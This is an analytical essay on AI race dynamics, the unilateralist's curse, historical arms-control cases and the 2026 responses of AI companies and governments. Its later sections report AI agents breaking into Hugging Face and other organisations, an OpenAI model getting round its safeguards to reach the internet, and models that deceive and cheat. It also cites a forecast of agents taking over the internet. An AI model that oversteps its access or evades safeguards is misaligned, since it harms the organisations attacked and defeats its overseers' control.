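Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team knows how close its nearest rival is and is only as careful as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

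This is compatible with the case for inspections, because the two concern different information. Inspections can show that a rival has kept its promise to hold back, which makes it safer to do the same, whereas knowing that the rival is just behind makes it tempting to take fewer precautions. AI companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, so they learn a good deal about their rivals' progress and much less about their rivals' caution.

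The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that every team has to race and that, at full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. People who want to live would presumably consider the disaster worse. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is possible partly because a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the risk through steps such as merging teams and sharing discoveries. Several founders of AI companies instead added teams by starting new laboratories, which they meant to be more careful than the existing ones.

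### The least cautious developer

Even developers who want only what is best for humanity may disagree about whether a system is safe. Suppose ten of them independently assess the same kind of dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead, which may be enough to cause a disaster.

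Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when each member of a group acts on its own judgement, the group takes a risky step more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, begins with a similar problem at auctions. The winning bidder usually valued the item most highly, and so quite likely paid too much. In the same way, the first developer to release a dangerous system tends to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

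The 65% figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one goes ahead could be as low as 10%. But a developer that stands to make billions from a system may be more than 10% likely to persuade itself that the system is safe. The risk also depends on the number of developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete with the leading companies, but cheaper methods might change that.

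Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. If six of the ten developers had to judge a system safe before anyone could release it, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000, again assuming independent mistakes. But the rule would also block some safe and useful systems.

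*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that history doesn't support Bostrom and colleagues' principle, as they concede. People who defied the majority have often been right, and a world that always waited for agreement would have missed a lot of progress. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but it is less convincing for superintelligence, because nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

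Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that the problem shrinks when people consider that they might be wrong. A developer that sees that nine others have refused to release a similar system could ask what they noticed that it missed. This takes humility more than trust, but a company might find it hard to tell investors that it is holding back a product because its rivals disagree with its safety tests.

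### What people do when they can lose everything

The models describe what rational players would do. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested real people in groups of six. Each player received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, all six lost their remaining money with a probability that the researchers set at 10%, 50% or 90%.

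A fair share was €20 each. With a 90% chance of loss, players who paid their share in a successful group kept €20, while players in a group where nobody paid could expect only €4. With a 50% chance, players in either group could expect €20. With a 10% chance, players in a group that paid nothing could expect €36, so they had no selfish reason to cooperate. The 90% version is therefore the real test of whether people cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

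Only about half the groups passed it, according to the summary in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. The rest failed even though the players knew the size of the danger and exactly how much it would cost to prevent it, and could see that preventing it would leave them five times better off on average.

Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better if they played again. That is encouraging for smaller dangers, such as accidents with weaker AI systems, but not for extinction.

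*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold made cooperation "virtually assured" when people knew where the threshold was, even if they were uncertain how bad crossing it would be. When they were unsure where the threshold lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed.

The €40 game shows why. Suppose the other five players have paid in €100 between them, and missing the target carries a 90% chance of losing whatever money players have kept. If the target is certain to be €120, a player who adds the last €20 keeps €20, while one who adds nothing can expect €4. If the target is instead equally likely to be any amount up to €240, paying €20 improves the group's chance of success only a little, so the player can expect €11 after paying and €19 after refusing. A selfish player would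 now keep the money, even though the chance of loss after missing the target is still 90%.

AI looks much more like the uncertain version. Nobody knows which level of capability would let a system escape human control, so each developer can tell itself that the next step is probably safe. If the same pattern holds for AI, better evidence about where the danger begins may restrain developers more than warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be. Governments could agree on an artificial line, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Everyone would then at least know what counts as breaking the agreement, though the real danger might begin on either side of the line.

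*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups in a similar game also did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. When they could communicate, cooperative players kept cooperating after their group had fallen behind, but real free riders ignored the messages.

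Milinski's results may be too hopeful a guide to an AI race, for two reasons. First, a few free riders might do more damage in an AI race than in a climate game. If one of Milinski's six players pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each, but nine careful AI developers can't make up for a reckless tenth by being extra careful themselves. Second, no one in Milinski's game won a prize for being first, which is the main temptation in a race.

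In other respects the experiments may be too pessimistic. A student risking €40 has little reason to think as hard as a president would about a country's survival. The players were anonymous, while the American and Chinese governments know a great deal about each other. The players also had equal amounts of money, while the United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came a little closer to international politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three.

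The experiments are therefore better at showing what makes cooperation easier or harder than at predicting how often it will succeed. Half of Milinski's groups failed, but that doesn't mean the United States and China have a 50% chance of agreeing. The students couldn't inspect one another or sign a binding contract, whereas governments can do both and have used these tools against other shared dangers.

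## How earlier shared dangers were handled

Governments have signed agreements to limit nuclear and biological weapons, protect the ozone layer and slow climate change. Scientists have also agreed among themselves to hold back risky genetic research. The results of these agreements varied widely, and the best agreement was not the one covering the most dangerous technology. This suggests that people don't always cooperate when they have to.

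### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Fallout from such tests drifts across borders, so each side could detect cheating from outside the other's territory. The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because a small one could look like an earthquake and the superpowers couldn't agree on how many inspections to hold. The three countries gave up little, since they moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

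A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has not come into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations nevertheless detected all six North Korean tests, and no other country openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. International inspectors check that civilian nuclear material doesn't end up in bombs, but Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until after the 1991 Gulf War.

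In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason. Germany and Japan, for example, had less need for their own bombs because the United States had promised to defend them.

The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, also limited their own arsenals. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) explains that the New START treaty of 2010 allowed each country to deploy at most 1,550 long-range warheads and to inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Earlier treaties and the end of the Cold War helped reduce the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, the war in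 Ukraine disrupted them further, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits on weapon numbers for a while, but the United States didn't want limits on itself while China was building more weapons. The deal between the two rivals had stopped working once China became strong enough to matter.

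The NPT is also under strain. In May 2026 its members failed for the third review in a row to agree on a final document, mainly because of the conflict over Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) finds that countries still strongly support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out.

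In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Such statements can still lead to arms control agreements. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, and that their governments agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles two years later.

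The Quillette essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* credits nuclear weapons with keeping the peace, because leaders knew that a war between great powers would be suicidal. If so, the wish to live kept them from using the weapons, but not from building tens of thousands of them. This seriously weakens the hope that the same restraint will protect us from AI, because a superintelligence might escape control as soon as someone builds it.

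### Near-accidents

Fear of war doesn't prevent a war that starts by mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one man on board, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though historians still argue about the details.

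On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Everyone involved presumably wanted to live, but survival depended on a few people judging correctly within minutes. Petrov was also able to overrule his warning system, and an officer who had learned to trust it completely might not have done so.

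The Cuban missile crisis made both governments more careful. Within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed the first nuclear test ban treaty. A crisis can therefore scare rivals into cooperating, as long as it doesn't end in disaster.

### The ozone layer

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is probably the best example of successful cooperation. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before researchers had firmly established the cause, two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

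The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments soon tightened it to a full phase-out. Poorer countries got extra time and funding to switch. Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and every country eventually joined.

Limiting CFCs was fairly cheap because a few large companies made most of them and could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years but endorsed international limits in 1986.

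Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Giving them up was a small sacrifice for the United States. Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, because germs were unreliable weapons and the country had nuclear ones.

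The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the truth in 1992.

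Better inspections might not have solved the problem, because laboratories can use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. Still, no country has openly used biological weapons in a major war since the convention took effect. Moral disgust and fear of infecting one's own side probably helped, so it's hard to know how much the convention contributed.

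### Genetic engineering

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms might spread disease. Researchers appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could continue under safety measures that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should be put off.

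The American government turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, so scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants. It relaxed them over the following years as experience showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared. The pause delayed the scientists by only some months, and most of the experiments they gave up were ones they were worried about themselves.

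Editing the DNA of human embryos was harder to control. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create children this way until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Some of his colleagues had known about the plan. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its laws.

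One man was enough to break the agreement, but others did not rush to copy him. Dozens of countries ban the practice, and most scientists condemned him. This restraint may not last. In 2025 several American start-ups said they wanted to develop embryo editing, and parents might one day pay a lot for it.

### Climate change

Most countries signed a climate treaty in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets, but the United States never ratified it and Canada pulled out when it was clearly going to miss its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and reports its emissions, with no penalty for missing the target. The United States has left that agreement twice.

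People burn fossil fuels for transport, heating, electricity and industry, so cutting emissions was expensive for almost everyone, while most of the benefit went to other countries and later generations. This was a bigger obstacle than lack of information, since countries can estimate each other's emissions fairly well from fuel statistics, with help from satellites. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

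Cooperation on climate change has had some success. Government subsidies helped make solar panels and batteries much cheaper, and forecasters now expect somewhat less warming than they did before the Paris Agreement. Much of this progress came from making it cheaper to cut emissions, so countries had less need to make sacrifices for one another.

### Comparing the five cases

| Danger | Visible harm | Main actors | Cost of holding back | Ease of checking | Disaster first? |
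|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very clear after Hiroshima | Two at first, nine now | High for rivals, lower for protected allies | Good for most tests and missiles, poor for secret programmes | Yes |
| Ozone loss | Clear measurements | A few large producers | Low once substitutes existed | Good | No, but a clear warning |
| Biological weapons | Mostly hidden | Any country with good laboratories | Low for nuclear powers | Very poor | No recent one |
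| Genetic engineering | None in 1975 | Few laboratories, later thousands | Low at first | Poor | No |
| Climate change | Slow, now clear | Almost everyone | High but falling | Fairly good | No single one |

How hard it is to give up the dangerous technology seems to matter most. Scientists could measure both ozone loss and greenhouse gases, but CFCs were much easier to replace than coal and oil. Inspection matters too. The Soviet Union had a chance to cheat even on a promise that demanded little of it, because nobody could inspect its laboratories. A disaster doesn't guarantee restraint, since Hiroshima led to an arms race, and countries agreed to protect the ozone layer without first suffering a disaster. But five famous cases are far too few to separate these causes, and people may remember them partly because the outcomes were so striking.

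### Where AI fits

Optimists can argue that companies could limit their losses by continuing to sell current models and giving up only the most dangerous ones. Specialised medical AI might then serve as a substitute, as new refrigerants did for CFCs. But nobody has a substitute for the power that a superintelligence might give its owner. Quillette estimates that ending efforts that lead to superintelligence could "quickly" result in more than a billion deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so reaching a billion would take 16 years even if AI could prevent every death. The true loss from waiting may be far smaller, but it is still much greater than the loss from giving up spray cans.

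AI might be easier to inspect than biological weapons, because inspectors could count large data centres as they once counted missiles. But the outside of a data centre reveals as little about the work inside as the outside of a biology laboratory does, and a finished model can be copied, unlike a warhead. AI therefore seems harder to inspect than missiles but easier than biological weapons, and it could become harder if developers need fewer chips.

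The small number of actors is encouraging for now. Most of the computing capacity is in two countries, so AI looks more like the ozone case than the climate case. But if training becomes much cheaper, AI could resemble genetic engineering, where one person with a modest laboratory broke an agreement that nearly everyone else kept.

People can also already see some harm from AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and AI companies themselves publish warnings. But no instrument can measure the danger of losing control of AI the way instruments measured the ozone hole, and people who use AI every day see its benefits much more often than its harms.

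There has been no AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima. Hinton hopes that an AI "Chernobyl" would make leaders take the danger seriously. History gives this some support, since governments agreed to warn one another of nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They could do so because the disaster left almost all of humanity alive and in control. The ozone agreement is a better model for extinction risks because governments acted on a warning, although they had a cheap alternative to the chemicals causing the damage.

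### What past survival proves

Nobody would be left to record humanity's extinction, so our survival so far is weaker evidence that we will survive AI than people sometimes assume. The blog post *we live in the luckiest timeline* goes so far as to conclude that past survival gives us "basically zero insight" into existential risks.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed a more careful version of this argument, mainly for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like ours, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on only 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their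 past, although the true chance of an eruption was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

If *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If nobody could survive an event, we would never find it in our past, however likely it was. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates that use history to judge the likelihood of events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the histories we could never observe the "anthropic shadow".

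Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this argument leaves out some of the evidence. Few people survive for long on dangerous planets, so our long history is a sign that ours is not one of them. Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption every million years, and a million calmer ones, each with a one in 11 chance. People again survive each eruption 10% of the time. After 11 million years, about 38,600 of the calmer planets and only 540 of the dangerous ones will have survivors with exactly one eruption in their past. People with that history should therefore think they are about 70 times more likely to live on a calmer planet than a dangerous one, so the historical rate of one in 11 is a good guide to their risk.

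Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, whose life never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She could clearly learn something from Earth's long survival. People on Earth have essentially the same facts about the volcanoes, so Thomas sees no reason for them to draw a different conclusion.

In the forum discussion *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Rose (2024) was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with Thomas entirely. Lukas Finnveden found in the same discussion that one theory of how to reason about our place among all observers could leave a small effect. In his example, it raised the probability of being in a dangerous world from 35.7% to 38.5%. He considers that theory unreasonable, so Thomas's criticism looks right for long records.

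The selection effect is also small for nuclear war, because many people would probably survive one. If a war had a 50% chance of happening and people had an 80% chance of surviving to study it, the historical record would understate the danger by a factor of only about 1.1 under the formula of Ćirković and colleagues.

But a short record is weak evidence even without any selection effect. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, they would have had a 46% chance of getting through those years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only two to one. It is strong evidence against a yearly risk as high as 5%, which would have given them only a 2% chance.

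Near-accidents are informative because people survive to study them. If there had been ten, each with a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war would have been only about 35%. Nobody knows the real chances, but a peaceful record that includes the Arkhipov and Petrov incidents is less reassuring than one without near-accidents.

Natural dangers are different because the record is much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. If that risk were one in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. But they deliberately left out dangers that people create. There is no such record for AI, because humanity has not lived with superintelligence.

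## How companies and governments have responded to the dangers of AI

A first test of how people react when AI does something alarming came in 2026, when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers several times. The companies that built the systems had to decide in public how to respond.

### The warnings of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the most serious case, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several others. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its systems had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model in August. In September Google admitted that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The research laboratory Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into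 a Canadian government website. The agents behaved much like OpenAI's, but Transluce could not confidently say whose they were.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that more capable agents with the same bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried in September that a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. This is one man's forecast, and its deadline falls between March and September 2027.

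### Letters and promises before the summer

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused. Musk launched his own AI company that year.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His point about research is reasonable, but companies and governments could also have used the time since 2023 to agree on inspections and limits, which take years to negotiate.

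A second open letter in late 2025 asked for much more. Tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, according to Scher and colleagues, but developers carried on.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, as a developer in a trust dilemma might. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

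### What the companies did after July

After the attack on Hugging Face, companies began to give up training time. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These interruptions were short, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its pause.

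Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators check its promises by giving them roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

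Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product. The title of his essay echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies that the essay links to.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. This required no sacrifice, but OpenAI had to act on it later that month, when one of its internal models got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it says hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

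OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This is probably the clearest sacrifice of the year, since the company had a finished product it could have sold. But the halt didn't stop OpenAI's progress for long, and a later version, Astra 6.2, has since reached reviewers.

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay, moving the pre-training of Anthropic's next model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, from November to January at the earliest. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies must slow down enough to get through the most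 dangerous stretch safely. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic is using the time to move engineers from improving its models' abilities to making them safer. Dozens have already changed teams and more than 100 others are doing so, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws, which is useful work, though the number suggests how much was wrong beforehand.

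A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also want common standards, so that a company that takes time over safety doesn't lose out to a faster one. But there is no agreed way to measure how much more intelligent than people a system is, so developers could disagree about whether they had reached the next threshold.

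### How much time did the delays buy?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

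The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he explains that Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, and admits that his group's model probably underestimates the effect a little. The two estimates can both be right, because a company can lose an important commercial advantage without slowing the field much.

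Lifland thinks the 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. He estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. Lifland expects this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

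The first delay is about as long as the wait itself, because a company that can use only models at least 60 days old for its research reaches each result roughly 60 days late. The second delay is longer because the slower research also delays later models. These forecasts are uncertain and come from a group that favours slowing down, but they suggest that a short wait before every new model does more good than a longer delay to one training run.

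Outsiders also can't easily confirm that Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches points out that nobody else had seen the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already told investors, in its October filing for the sale of its shares, that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches still believes that the schedule changed, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. But Anthropic kept selling new products, and released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

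Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough for it to resume, and which research counts as safety research that may use a new model immediately. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could check both decisions if it shows them enough. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

Amodei hopes that good behaviour will spread through a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so having every company copy them would not make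 us safe.

### Promises and laws in Washington

On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It is more specific than a statement of concern, and a company that ignored it would at least be embarrassed. However, the companies can monitor themselves more carefully, as they promised, without slowing AI development.

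Amodei now says that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law will make every company comply. The Argentine newspaper La Nación summarises his five principles for such a law in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
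- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like that of employees would check that safety controls work as the company describes.
- **A waiting period.** Developers could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this.
- **Limits tied to safety.** Regulators could stop developers from training or using models above certain levels of capability until their safeguards had caught up.

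The second and fifth principles are more demanding than anything the companies have agreed to, because somebody other than the developer would have the final say. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have this power. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. These are good reasons to publish the regulator's decisions and allow appeals. They're weaker reasons to have no regulator, since the developers would then make the same decisions with money at stake.

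The public seems to want rules for AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a poll in which 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. They are also weak evidence of how people vote, because someone can favour AI rules and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

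Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA. But Trump, who remains president, has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. The new Congress can therefore hold hearings and draft bills more easily than it can pass a strict law.

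Companies already have some binding duties under European Union law and the laws of a few American states, including some that concern outside auditors. Congress is debating whether a federal law should replace the state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Washington and Beijing

Rivalry with China is the usual reason for not slowing AI development. On 9 September, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. About two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

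Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American account doesn't define an incident. It's also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). This matters because a country might hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its systems were. If an American model broke into a Chinese company during a secret test, for example, American officials would have to choose between warning Beijing and protecting the secret.

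Bessent sounded more cooperative in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods is a sensible start because both sides benefit from a safer rival and neither has to give up its lead. The danger is that a good test of what a model can do also helps developers improve it.

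On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. This was the clearest binding step the US government took that autumn. It was aimed at a rival, and although it may slow AI development in China, it does not slow American companies.

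In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached the unwritten agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. Bessent later described it as a rule for starting major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's state news agency reported that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

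Both governments now say they want people to stay in control of AI, which is roughly the common interest Geoffrey Hinton hoped they would recognise, but neither has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that talks with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". Scientists nevertheless called in October for an international body to oversee AI.

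Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI and chips, and that results on farm trade could build trust. The nuclear powers also built trust slowly, but there may be less time to do so with AI, because it might help to build its own successor.

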